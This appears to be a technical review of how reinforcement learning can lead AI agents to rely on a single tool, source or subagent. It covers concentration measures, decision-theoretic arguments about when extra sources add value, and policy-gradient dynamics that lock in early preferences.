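# When AI Agents Come to Rely on a Single Source, Tool or Subagent

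## Channels, routing policies and how concentration is measured

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps and uses outside tools such as search engines, databases, code interpreters and other models. Most agents can get the same information from several sources. Training can narrow that choice until nearly all calls go to one source, and a fault in that source then affects nearly every answer.

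Suppose a research agent has three search tools: general web search, a database of scientific papers and a news archive. At first it uses all three. It then trains on a few thousand questions and receives a reward for each correct final answer. By the end of training it calls only web search, even for questions about drug trials, where the paper database would have been better.

That agent is invented, but some published systems behave much like it. *MLToolBench* (2026) compares agents for machine-learning development after different kinds of training. An agent rewarded only for the final outcome used two distinct tools over nine calls on average, while one whose reward also scored segments of the work used eight over eleven calls. These figures were measured after training, so they don't show whether the first agent narrowed its choice of tools or never broadened it. In *GRASP*, Gandhi,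 Lee and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with three retrieval tools and added a small bonus for finding evidence through both of its search tools, to keep it from repeatedly calling just one. The agent did not come to rely on a single tool.

The evidence on this narrowing is uneven. A few groups have observed tool use changing during training. Others have measured finished models without knowing how the developers trained them. Much of the remaining evidence comes from systems with a similar structure, such as recommender systems, and applies to agents only by analogy.

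### How training shapes the choice

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard description, in which the agent observes a state s (the question and everything it has read so far), takes an action a (such as another search or a final answer) and receives a reward. Its policy, written π(a|s), gives each possible action a probability in that state. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, and training adjusts the model's weights so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

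An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. For example, it might be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It takes little computation but contains no information about which step helped.

To turn rewards into updates, many recent systems use group-relative training. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets a score, called its advantage, relative to the others:

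Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If three of eight attempts at a question are right, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question adds no reward signal. Some systems use a simpler version that centres each reward within its group, as *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) does in training customer support agents.

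The advantage applies to the whole attempt. Gandhi and colleagues exclude the text that tools return from the update, so the advantage affects only what the model wrote, including its tool calls. The update therefore reinforces a web search call in a successful attempt even if the agent already had what it needed.

### Channels and routing policies

A channel is anything an agent can consult or delegate to for information: a tool, a search provider, a website, another model, or a subagent (a model instance that carries out part of a task for another model). A routing policy, π(c|x), is the learned rule that gives each channel c a probability of being used for an input x. For each input, the probabilities sum to 1. A channel's share is the fraction of calls, tokens or citations that goes to it over a whole body of work.

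Several kinds of decision fit this form. With tool calls, x is the question plus the history so far, and the channels are the tools. With web sources, the channels are the sites behind a page of search results. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) studies this choice by giving agents up to ten results per search and letting them select which to present. The agents cannot open the pages. Subagents can also be channels. *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a small language model which of several retrieval agents should get a query. In model routing, a separate router maps each query to one model from a pool. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) survey this work in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*.

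The same formula turns up inside a single neural network. In a mixture-of-experts network a small router sends each token, roughly a word or part of a word, to a few of many subnetworks called experts. As *RouterInterp* (2026) sets out, the router computes a score h for each expert, converts the scores into probabilities and keeps the k highest:

π(c|x) = exp(h(x)_c) / Σⱼ exp(h(x)_j)

In a mixture-of-experts model, researchers can read the routing probabilities directly from the router. An agent chooses after writing out its reasoning in free text, so the practical way to estimate its probabilities is to run the same input many times and count how often it makes each choice. The two systems also differ in other ways, even when the same formula is applied to both. An expert that gets no tokens gets no training, whereas a search engine doesn't get worse because one agent doesn't use it.

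The model's own memory is another channel. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) reports a reinforcement learning run, in a single configuration, that rewarded final answers. Between steps 300 and 400, the fraction of workflows with no recorded search rose from 0.5% to 100%, and exact-match accuracy fell from 26.0% to 21.8%. At step 400, a log that counted only tool calls would have had no shares to compute. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* anticipated the opposite habit, looking something up every time, in its customer support training. Only half of the 4,270 training dialogues needed the company's knowledge base.

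### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few channels receive most of the calls. Suppose that midway through training, the research agent from the opening sends 90% of its calls to web search, 5% to the paper database and 5% to the news archive. The usual measures then have the following values, where sᵢ is the share of channel i and n is the number of channels. The Gini formula takes the shares in order from smallest to largest.

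| Measure | Formula | Shares 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | Three equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | max sᵢ | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Entropy H | −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| Effective number of channels | exp(H) | 1.48 | 3 |
| Herfindahl index | Σ sᵢ² | 0.815 | 0.33 |
| Inverse Herfindahl | 1 / Σ sᵢ² | 1.23 | 3 |
| Gini coefficient | 2 Σ i·sᵢ / n − (n + 1) / n | 0.57 | 0 |

Entropy measures how unpredictable the next call is. Web search contributes 0.90 × 0.105 = 0.095 and the other two tools 0.05 × 3.00 = 0.150 each, for a total of 0.394. The exponential of this total gives an effective number of 1.48, which means the agent is as concentrated, by this measure, as one that splits its calls evenly over about one and a half tools. The Herfindahl index, which economists use for market concentration, is the chance that two calls picked at random went to the same channel, here 81.5%.

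*Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (Martino and Elvira, 2026) shows that most of these counts belong to one family, (Σ sᵢ^β)^(1/(1−β)). The parameter β controls how much weight small shares get, and the count never rises as β increases. At β = 0, the formula counts every channel that gets any use, which is 3 here. It approaches exp(H) as β approaches 1, and equals the inverse Herfindahl at β = 2. As β grows without limit, the count approaches one divided by the largest share, which is 1.11 here.

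The choice of measure hardly matters with three tools, but it can matter a great deal with websites. If one site gets half of an agent's citations and fifty others get 1% each, the entropy-based effective number is about 14, the inverse Herfindahl is 3.9 and the reciprocal of the largest share is 2. All three are correct, but a report that gives only the first makes the agent look far less dependent on the leading site than it is.

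The Gini coefficient depends on how many channels the analyst lists, including idle ones. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), a study of a decentralised AI network, describes the coefficient's range as 0 for perfect equality to 1 for perfect concentration, but with n channels the maximum is 1 − 1/n, or 0.67 for three. Adding seven tools that the research agent never calls raises the agent's Gini from 0.57 to 0.87, while exp(H) stays at 1.48. Gini figures from studies with different lists of sources are therefore hard to compare.

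The choice of what to count matters as much as the formula. *MTA-Agent* (2026) reports tool use before and after reinforcement learning for an agent that answers questions about images. The fraction of tasks with at least one web search rose from 72% to 99%, and the fraction with at least one reverse image search rose from 55% to 79%. But the agent's average number of turns also rose, from 2.27 to 4.28, which gave each tool more chances to appear. Web search's share of all calls could therefore have risen or fallen.

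The formulas also don't measure whether two channels differ in substance, so two search tools that query the same index count as two channels. *Harness-G* (2026) found a related problem in search agents trained with reinforcement learning. Across attempts at the same question, the model kept wording its queries differently, but those queries came to retrieve the same set of evidence. Counting distinct queries would therefore have made its exploration look healthy.

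A low effective number is not necessarily a fault. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) proposes computing entropy from agent logs and treats it as a descriptive signal. On this reading, low tool entropy may mean sound specialisation or rigidity, and distinguishing the two requires looking at the task and the results.

### Balanced in total, concentrated for each task

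Shares over a whole workload can hide complete dependence on a single channel for each type of task. Suppose an agent has ten tools and ten equally common types of task, and always sends medical questions to tool 1, legal questions to tool 2, and so on. Each tool gets 10% of the calls, so the effective number is 10, the highest possible, but within each type of task it is 1. If tool 1 goes down or starts returning false results, every medical answer is at risk.

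Two entropies distinguish the cases. H(C) is the entropy of the overall shares, and H(C|X) is the entropy of the choice within each type of task, averaged over the types. Their difference, I = H(C) − H(C|X), is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the type of task helps predict which channel the agent will use. In the example, H(C) is ln 10, or about 2.30, and H(C|X) is zero. An agent that spread every type of task evenly over all ten tools would have the same H(C) but zero mutual information.

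H(C|X) can never exceed H(C), so a low effective number over the whole workload guarantees concentration within the average type of task. If the effective number is high, the average type of task may still be concentrated, or it may not.

Research on mixture-of-experts networks, which are analogous, has measured this gap directly. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) found that experts can carry balanced total loads while the router strongly favours different experts for different subject areas, and that this specialisation increases towards the deeper layers. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) aims to increase this specialisation, using a version of the mutual information that replaces H with the logarithm of the inverse Herfindahl. Designers of these networks want specialised experts, but for an agent whose channels are outside parties, high mutual information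 also means that each type of task has a single point of failure.

If a log contains only one call for each kind of question, the estimate of the per-task figure, H(C|X), will be zero whatever the agent's habits are. A meaningful estimate requires repeated runs of the same task, or question types broad enough to contain many calls.

### Share and reliance

Reliance is how much an agent's output changes when someone changes what a channel returns. Even a complete record of which channels get the calls can't measure this, because it doesn't show what the agent does with the replies. An agent can rely heavily on a channel that gets a small share of its calls, or very little on one that gets a large share.

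Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *ToolGate* that frequent tool use often had little visible effect on the agent they examined, a finished model that answers questions about images. They logged 15,782 tool calls and asked for the model's best answer immediately before and after each one. The answer stayed the same in 78.3% of cases, went from wrong to right in 11.8% and from right to wrong in 9.9%. Some of the unchanged cases may still have been useful, since a tool can supply something that matters only several steps later. But in a controlled test in the same paper, a single tool reply had a large effect. When a detector's report correctly confirmed that an object was in the picture, the model gave a probability of 0.993 that the object was visible. When the report falsely stated that the detector had found nothing, the probability dropped to 0.142.

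Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured reliance across 14 finished models by altering the part of a tool's reply that bears on the answer. Their adoption rate is how often the altered content ends up in the agent's final answer. For plausible errors, it averaged 68.0% with web search, 40.1% with a subagent and 35.5% with a code executor. Adoption alone doesn't establish a fault, because an agent calls a tool to learn what it doesn't know. They therefore also report an override rate, which is the adoption rate on questions the model answers correctly without the tool. This was 56.4% with web search, 26.8% with a subagent and 33.5% with a code executor. In a further test, where a subagent read long documents and reported back, adoption reached 94.7%.

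Call counts can also mislead. Yang and colleagues found that agents often made more calls when the replies were corrupt, and that agents sometimes questioned a reply in their reasoning traces but still used it in the final answer. A rising share of calls may therefore come from agents trying to check the replies.

Removing a channel measures its usefulness, which is separate from concentration, since an agent trained without the channel can learn to work around the gap. When Gandhi and colleagues retrained their agent without keyword search, exact-match accuracy fell from 51.0% to 49.8%. Without semantic search, which matches meaning instead of wording, it fell to 43.8%.

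Neither share nor reliance is enough on its own to measure concentration. Suppose an agent sends 90% of its calls to channel A and changes its answer after 5% of them, and sends 5% of its calls to channel B and changes its answer after 90% of them. Out of 1,000 total calls, each channel changes 45 answers.

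## When relying on one channel is reasonable and when it is a failure

Sending every call to one channel can be the best policy. Consulting a second source takes resources, and often its reply can't change the answer. Decision theory has exact methods for working out when a second source is worth consulting. These methods describe an ideal decision-maker, so they provide a standard for judging agents but aren't evidence of how agents behave.

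### What another source is worth

The value of information is the gain in expected payoff from seeing a signal before acting. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines it, in slightly different notation, as

V = E[ maxₐ E(u(a, θ) | s) ] − maxₐ E(u(a, θ))

where θ is the unknown fact, a is the answer or action, u is the payoff and s is the signal. The last term is the best the agent can do without the signal. Take a yes-or-no question with even odds, where a right answer earns 1. Guessing earns 0.5 on average. A source that is right 90% of the time raises this to 0.9, so its value is 0.4.

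A second source can add nothing to an agent's accuracy even if it is accurate and independent of the first. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) considers two sources that are right with probabilities p₁ > p₂ > 0.5. The agent should give their shared answer when they agree and the better source's answer when they disagree. Either way it gives the better source's answer, so its accuracy is p₁p₂ + p₁(1 − p₂) = p₁. An 80% source therefore adds nothing if the agent already has a 90% source's answer, even though by itself it would beat a coin flip by 30 percentage points.

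Shared errors reduce the value of extra sources further. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number tends to be very low. For n equally precise estimates whose errors all have pairwise correlation ρ, the equivalent number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). At ρ = 0.5, three sources are worth 1.5 independent ones, ten are worth 1.8, and no number of sources is worth more than 2. An agent that divides its calls evenly among ten news sites has an effective number of channels of 10, but if the sites all rewrite the same agency reports, it gets little more information than it would from one of them.

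These values depend on the question and the payoff, but the statistician David Blackwell studied a ranking of sources that holds for all questions and payoffs. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) used a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman: source A is more informative than source B if, in every decision problem, a decision-maker using A can attain any expected loss attainable with B. Blackwell related this to a simpler test, whether someone could reproduce B's replies by adding random noise to A's. If so, B is a "garbling" of A. Blackwell proved in 1951 that A is then always more informative, but proved the converse only for two possible states of the world. Sherman and Stein extended the equivalence to any finite number of outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without the restriction to finite outcomes.

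The 90% source outranks the 80% source on this test because randomly flipping one in eight of the 90% source's answers makes it right 80% of the time (0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8). An agent that can make only one call should therefore choose the 90% source, whatever the payoffs. Blackwell also proved that adding the same independent third source to both sides leaves the ranking unchanged. But many pairs of sources can't be ranked, because each is better for some problem. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) shows that some of these pairs can be ranked once a suitable independent source is available alongside them.

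A low-ranked source can still add information. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* points out that the ranking depends on each source taken alone, so it doesn't show how their errors are related. If the 80% source is a copy of the 90% source with one answer in eight altered, it adds nothing. If its errors are independent, a disagreement lowers the probability that the 90% source is right from 90% to 69%. That wouldn't change a yes-or-no answer, but it could be enough to make the agent ask someone else.

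### Three sources and a vote

Suppose there is a third source, also right 80% of the time, and all three make independent errors. An agent that consults all three and follows the majority is right whenever at least two of them are:

0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.864 + 0.064 = 0.928

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) describes Nitzan and Paroush's result that, with independent sources of known accuracy, the optimal rule weights each vote by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the source's accuracy. The weights here are 2.20, 1.39 and 1.39. Together the two weaker sources outweigh the best one, 2.77 to 2.20, so no other way of combining the three answers does better than a plain majority vote.

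Either weak source alone adds nothing to the best one, but the two together add 0.028. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, call two signals complements if, in all decision problems, each becomes more valuable when the other is available. In this problem, the two weak sources act as complements once the agent has heard from the best one. *All Substitution Is Local* (2026) ties such effects to the decision-maker's current beliefs. In that paper, a source is complementary when its replies cannot yet push belief across the point where the decision changes. Here, one contrary reply lowers confidence in the best source's answer to 69%, and the agent keeps that answer. Two contrary replies lower it to 36%, and the agent changes its answer.

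Calls also take time and money. If the two extra calls together deduct more than 0.028 from the reward, or 0.014 each, the vote yields less net reward than the best source alone. With a deduction of 0.02 per extra call, the possible policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Average extra calls | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best source only | 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Best source plus one other | 1 | 0.900 | 0.880 |
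| All three, majority vote | 2 | 0.928 | 0.888 |
| Best source plus one other, with the third only if they disagree | 1.26 | 0.928 | 0.903 |

The last policy always gives the same answer as the full vote, but it needs the third source only 26% of the time. It beats the single source at any price up to about 0.022 per call. At a price of 0.02, then, the single source beats the full vote, but the last policy beats both. An agent in training could still miss this policy, because it has to learn both to ask a second source and to ask a third when the first two conflict. An agent that has learned only to ask a second source earns 0.880, less than if it never checked.

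Now suppose an attacker takes control of the best source with probability q and makes it always wrong. Under attack, the vote is right only if both weak sources are right, which happens 64% of the time. Overall, the vote's accuracy is 0.928 − 0.288q and the single source's is 0.9 − 0.9q. After the 0.04 penalty for two extra calls, the vote's reward is 0.888 − 0.288q, which is higher than the single source's once q exceeds 0.012 / 0.612, or about 2%. At q = 10%, the reward is 0.859 for the vote and 0.810 for the single source. If q = 0 in training, the single source's reward is higher by 0.012 on average, and nothing in training shows that the vote does better under attack.

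The vote reduces the damage from the attack but doesn't undo it. An agent that knew about the attack would drop the best source, ask one of the others and be right 80% of the time. Comparing sources also gives a warning that an agent making only one call would miss, because the best source's rate of disagreement with either of the others rises from 26% to 80% under attack.

All of this depends on the errors being independent. If the two weak sources are copies of the best one, each with one answer in eight altered at random, the vote is right 88.75% of the time, which is worse than using the single source, even if calls are free. When the original is always wrong, the vote is right one time in 64. If the three sources keep their accuracies but their errors overlap in the worst possible way, the vote could be right only 75% of the time.

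*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) makes a formal case for using one source. Its decision-maker knows how good each source is but not how the sources are correlated, and wants the highest payoff that can be guaranteed whatever the correlation. With two states of the world and two actions, the solution is to use the best source and ignore the rest. In the paper's example, patients are equally likely to have Covid or flu, and a treatment gains 30 for a Covid patient and loses 20 for a flu patient. Coughing occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and fever in 50% and 90%. Treating everyone who coughs guarantees an average of 8.5 per patient, treating everyone without fever guarantees 6.5, and no rule that uses both symptoms guarantees more than 8.5.

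The proof assumes that each source's accuracy is known and fixed. A compromised source breaks that assumption, so relying on one source, the safest policy against unknown correlation, gives no protection if that source fails.

### Four kinds of reliance

Whether heavy reliance on a channel is a fault depends on how the agent came to rely on it and whether the reasons for doing so still hold. Routing collapse means relying on one or a few channels more than their usefulness for the inputs justifies. It can arise in several ways, which require different tests.

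| Case | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted reliance | The agent has compared the channels, and its choice is the best for its inputs, costs included, both in training and in use | Make the agent use the alternatives on a sample of current tasks. Its reward should fall |
| Premature commitment | Concentration set in before the agent had tried the alternatives enough to compare them | Count early trials of each channel, and repeat the training run to see whether the favourite changes |
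| Reliance on a misleading cue | The agent chooses by a feature that accompanied quality in training but doesn't cause it | Change the feature and leave the channels alone. The agent's choice will change |
| Reliance warranted in training but not in use | The channel was the best one for the training tasks and no longer is | Compare the channels again on current tasks |

The research agent with a web search tool, a paper database and a news archive can illustrate all four. Suppose that for questions about drug trials the database is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and each extra call costs 0.03. Even the cheaper check, which asks for a third opinion only when the first two disagree, now costs 0.038 on average and raises accuracy by 0.028. The agent is therefore justified in sending every drug-trial question to the database alone,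 as long as the chance that the database is compromised stays below about 1.6%.

To illustrate premature commitment, suppose instead that web search is right 70% of the time and the database 80%. Web search will have the better record 23% of the time after five tries of each, but only about 4% of the time after a hundred tries of each. An agent that settles on a favourite after five tries will often choose the wrong one, and if it then stops calling the database, it won't get the evidence it needs to correct the mistake. An early choice that turns out to be right is still premature, since the agent had no good evidence for it. *TimeClaw* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes early collapse from a preference learned from evidence.

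Narrowing to fewer sources over time can be reasonable. *All Substitution Is Local* cites a 2019 result by Che and Maierendorff that the optimal way to divide attention moves from diversification to concentration as beliefs sharpen. But a series of sensible choices can also end badly. *Overabundant Information and Learning Traps* (2018) presents a mathematical model of people, not AI agents, who choose information sources one after another and pass on what they learn. Under some conditions the community learns as fast as possible, but under others past information leads each new member to choose sources that keep learning slow, and the community stays stuck with them. The agent that earns 0.880 for a lone second opinion is in a similar position, because its next step doesn't look worthwhile even though a better policy lies two steps away.

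A misleading cue might be a tool's position in the list that the agent sees. Suppose the 90% tool comes first in 95% of training tasks and one of the 80% tools comes first in the rest. An agent that always calls the first tool is right 89.5% of the time, and one that has learned which tool is best is right 90% of the time. Because the gap is only half a percentage point, training only weakly favors the second agent. If the developer later shuffles the list, the first agent's accuracy drops to 83.3%. Anyone who can get a tool placed at the top of the list can capture all of the first agent's calls.

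In the fourth case, the agent had good reasons for its choice, but they no longer apply. Say the news archive was right on 90% of the training questions, but its publisher then stopped updating it, and it is now right on only 60% of current ones. The agent's weights no longer change, so it keeps calling the archive and its accuracy also falls to 60%. A majority vote among the archive and two independent sources that are each right 80% of the time would still be right 83% of the time. An attacker who compromises the archive can cause the same kind of drop suddenly and deliberately.

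During training, an agent may lose no visible reward by following a misleading cue or by relying on a channel that will later decline. But the two problems have different remedies. Retraining on recent tasks would stop the agent from relying on the outdated archive. It wouldn't fix an agent that picks the first tool in the list if the new tasks also put the best tool first.

### The argument that training produces a fragile agent

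The worked example suggests a general argument:

1. The reward counts both accuracy and the cost of calls.
2. During training, one channel is slightly better or cheaper than the others.
3. Optimisation sharpens small differences into near-exclusive use.
4. Training rarely contains compromised channels.
5. So the trained agent depends on one channel and has no learned defence against its failure.

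The claim about cost is the easiest to dispute. A plain outcome reward doesn't penalise calls, and the bonus in Gandhi and colleagues' training even encouraged using a second search tool. Without a penalty for calls, the vote earns 0.928 against 0.900, and training should favour it. Even a designer who cares about speed may not get it. In a benchmark of model routers, *RouterWorld* (Li, Emelin and colleagues, 2026) found that most routers overemphasised accuracy and ignored delay when they saw results only for the models they chose.

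Even if the reward formula doesn't penalise extra calls, a limit on turns or context length can discourage them, because each call uses up room the agent could have used for something else. Without any such limit or penalty, a single second opinion still doesn't increase the reward in the example, so the agent has to discover the three-way comparison before checking increases its reward. Developers of commercial agents seldom publish their reward functions, so outsiders can't tell how often they penalise calls.

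One channel is also rarely best at everything. If different channels are best for different inputs, optimisation should lead an agent to use each channel where it is best, rather than one for everything. De Oliveira and colleagues show this by adding a second treatment, designed for flu, to their example. Basing both decisions on one symptom guarantees 15 per patient, while basing the Covid treatment on coughing and the flu treatment on fever guarantees 17. With two states of the world, the decision-maker needs at most one fewer source than there are actions, however many sources are available.

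Specialisation does reduce how many answers a failure affects. If three equally common types of question each depend on a different source that is 90% accurate, one compromised source lowers overall accuracy by 0.30, compared with 0.90 if the agent used that source for every question. But every answer within the affected type is still wrong. The argument therefore still holds in a narrower form, which is that training leads the agent to depend on one channel for each type of question it can recognise.

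Training may sharpen a mixed policy toward one channel because a mixture earns less than the better of its parts. With a penalty of 0.02 per call, an agent that uses the single source with probability p and the full vote otherwise earns 0.888 + 0.012p on average, which is highest at p = 1. The gap of 0.012 is hard to detect because each attempt is either right or wrong, so chance dominates. It takes roughly 4,400 independent attempts of each kind for the gap to equal two standard errors, and a long training run can contain that many. In a shorter run, noise can still unbalance the policy, because an update can reinforce a lucky streak as readily as a real advantage.

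An agent that trains with live web search may learn some caution from false, outdated and slanted pages. But it mostly learns from such scattered errors how reliable a channel is on average, whereas an attacker who compromises a channel can choose which questions to corrupt. Rare attacks during training wouldn't help much either. If attacks occur in 1% of training tasks (q = 1%), the single source still earns 0.891 and the full vote 0.885, so training would reinforce sole reliance. A developer would have to plant false replies in more than about 2% of tasks before the reward favoured the vote.

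The conclusion that the agent has no learned defence applies only to defences that reinforcement learning would have had to teach it. A language model already knows a great deal before this training begins, so it may reject an implausible reply even if it was never rewarded for doing so. This knowledge may offer little protection, since the finished models that Yang and colleagues tested often adopted false content from web search, even on questions they answered correctly without it. The models' training methods are unknown, so the result is evidence that their defence is weak but does not show why.

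## How reinforcement learning turns a small lead into near-exclusive use

The argument that training produces a fragile agent depends on optimisation turning small differences between channels into near-exclusive use of one. A model with two channels shows how this can happen, and why a neglected channel recovers slowly even if it is better.

### Two channels and one gradient

Suppose an agent chooses between channels A and B. It keeps a score for each, θ_A and θ_B, and picks A with probability

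p = exp(θ_A) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B))

This is the softmax rule that mixture-of-experts routers use. Channel A earns D more reward than B on average, but the agent rarely uses A, so p is small.

Policy gradient training moves each score in the direction that raises the average reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient for each option: its probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. The average here is B's reward plus pD, so A beats it by (1 − p)D and B falls short of it by pD. This gives

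dθ_A/dt = p(1 − p)D
dθ_B/dt = −p(1 − p)D

The gap between the scores therefore grows at a rate of 2Dp(1 − p). Each unit of growth in the gap raises p by p(1 − p), so

dp/dt = 2D p²(1 − p)²

The factor p appears twice, once because an agent that seldom uses A collects little evidence about it, and again because a softmax probability close to zero barely changes when the scores change.

For small p, dp/dt is roughly 2Dp², so recovery takes about 1/(2Dp) units of time, where one unit is one update at a learning rate of 1. With D = 0.1, that is 500 units from p = 0.01 and 5,000 from p = 0.001. The table gives the exact times to reach an even split, along with two figures about sampling.

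| Starting probability of the better channel | Time to reach 50% | Groups of eight attempts that never use it | Tasks needed for 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 | 43% | 125 |
| 1% | 541 | 92% | 1,250 |
| 0.1% | 5,064 | 99% | 12,500 |

Group-relative training also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. For channels that are right 80% and 70% of the time, this division roughly halves the recovery time, which still grows as 1/p.

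Starting from an even split, the better channel reaches 90% of use after 66 units and 99% after 541. Because the equation is symmetric, if the other channel then becomes better by the same margin, returning to an even split takes another 541 units. So the longer training continues after the choice is settled, the harder the choice is to undo.

With two channels, the average gradient always points towards the better one, but with three it can raise the second-best channel's score faster than the best one's. Mei and colleagues consider options with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% converges quickly on the best option. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the second-best option's score at first rises 4.4 times as fast as the best one's, because both options have above-average rewards and the agent uses the second-best five times as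 often.

A lead can grow even between channels of equal quality. Suppose two channels always give the right answer and a third never does, and the agent starts with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%. If training follows the average gradient until the bad channel falls to 1%, the two good ones end at 82% and 17%. With a smaller initial lead, 26% to 24%, they end at 58% and 41%. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove more generally that in group-relative training, the log of the ratio between two correct options' probabilities grows in proportion to the difference between those probabilities. In their simulation with a small softmax policy, when all options started equal, chance gave one correct option more samples than the others, and training amplified this lead until that option dominated.

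### Too few tries to compare

Real training estimates the gradient from samples. If an agent makes eight attempts at a task and has a 1% chance of using channel A in each, the chance that no attempt uses A is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. Because the advantages in a group of attempts sum to zero, a group that uses only channel B leaves the two channels' probabilities unchanged in this simple model. If the attempts are longer and each has ten separate chances to choose a channel, the chance that none uses A drops to 45%.

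When a group does include A, it is usually in just one attempt, so the comparison is noisy. Suppose five of the seven attempts with B are right. The attempt with A then gets an advantage of +0.58 if it is right and −1.29 if it is wrong. One failure outweighs two successes, and a channel that is right 80% of the time fails in one such group out of five. By the earlier arithmetic, a hundred tries of each channel are usually enough to tell which is better, but at p = 0.01 it takes 1,250 tasks to collect a hundred tries of A.

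Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive the probability that a group changes the policy but contains no example of a rare correct behaviour:

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

Here N is the number of attempts, μ is the overall chance of a right answer and τ is the chance of getting a right answer by the rare route. For an agent that is right 70% of the time with B and 80% with A, and uses A 1% of the time, the probability is 41% with two attempts, 88% with eight and 77% with 32. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare route, so the probability is highest for middle sizes. The paper reports a matching pattern when language models learn mathematics by reinforcement learning. Compared with groups of two, groups of eight raised the success rate of a single attempt but lowered the chance that at least one of 256 attempts would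 succeed. This result concerns the variety of solutions, so it applies to channels only by analogy.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?*, observed this loss of comparisons while training a model to choose tools. Their policy picks one of the 16 possible subsets of four genomic analysis tools, and a second model with fixed weights answers the question using the tools' output. The policy receives anonymous slots instead of tool names, so it can learn about the tools only from the reward. During training, the policy's entropy fell by a factor of 3.3. The fraction of groups in which all six attempts earned the same reward, leaving nothing to learn from, rose from 66.9% to 80.0%. On one question, the trained policy put 98% of its probability on a single subset, so all six attempts would choose that subset 89% of the time. Test accuracy peaked 37.5% of the way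 through training, although the training reward rose another 21% after that.

They also tested whether wider coverage would help, using an alternative method that scores randomly drawn subsets regardless of what the policy currently prefers. When only the number of subsets per visit to a question varied, accuracy rose with each increase, from 49.6% with two subsets to 52.6% with all 16. The group-relative run, with six attempts drawn from its own policy, reached 45.5%. The two methods differ in other respects, including the reward, so coverage may not explain the whole difference between them.

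The more accurate policy also relied heavily on one tool, a predictor built on a genomic language model, which it used for 86.4% of the questions in the main benchmark. It never used the sequence composition tool. The group-relative policy called every tool at a similar rate whatever the type of question. Heavy use of one tool was largely warranted here, but never using the sequence composition tool limited the accuracy the policy could reach. Even a perfect choice among the other three tools would be 2.1 to 3.3 percentage points less accurate than a perfect choice among all four.

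People show a similar bias, called the hot stove effect after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) proposed that people and organisations can appear averse to risk or change because they repeat actions that have succeeded. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell explains that underestimates persist because learners avoid options that look bad, whereas they correct overestimates by returning to options that look good.

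Suppose many people each try a source five times, and the source is right 80% of the time. Those who see three or fewer right answers, about 26% of them, stop using it. They have seen it succeed 55% of the time on average, and because they never try it again, they never correct that estimate. The rest keep using it and learn its true accuracy. The average estimate across everyone is therefore 73%. Denrell extends the theory to learners who use the weaker-looking option less without abandoning it, which is closer to a softmax policy. An agent's weights don't hold an explicit estimate of each channel's accuracy, so the parallel is only that the agent also lacks evidence about the channels it avoids.

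### When training settles on the worse channel for good

Slow recovery is still recovery, but some training methods can settle on the worse option permanently. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed this with two options that always pay 1 and 0. They used natural policy gradient, which rescales each update by how strongly it affects the policy's probabilities. When the agent draws an option, that option's score changes by the learning rate times

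(reward − b) / probability of the option

where b is the baseline, the level of reward that counts as neutral. With b = −1, even the option that pays nothing looks better than neutral, so each draw makes the next draw of it more likely. In 100 runs of 200 steps, 5%, 14% or 22% ended on the worse option, depending on the step size, with larger steps failing more often. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 avoids the problem, since drawing the worse option then lowers its probability.

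The result extends beyond two options. In a simulated building of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, agents with lower baselines lost entropy faster and tended to get stuck on worse policies. With the lowest baseline, the agent ended up unable to reach any goal in time. Chung and colleagues also prove that natural policy gradient, with a correction for the altered sampling, finds the best option if a separate rule keeps the probability of sampling each option above a minimum. That minimum may shrink over time, but only more slowly than 1/√t.

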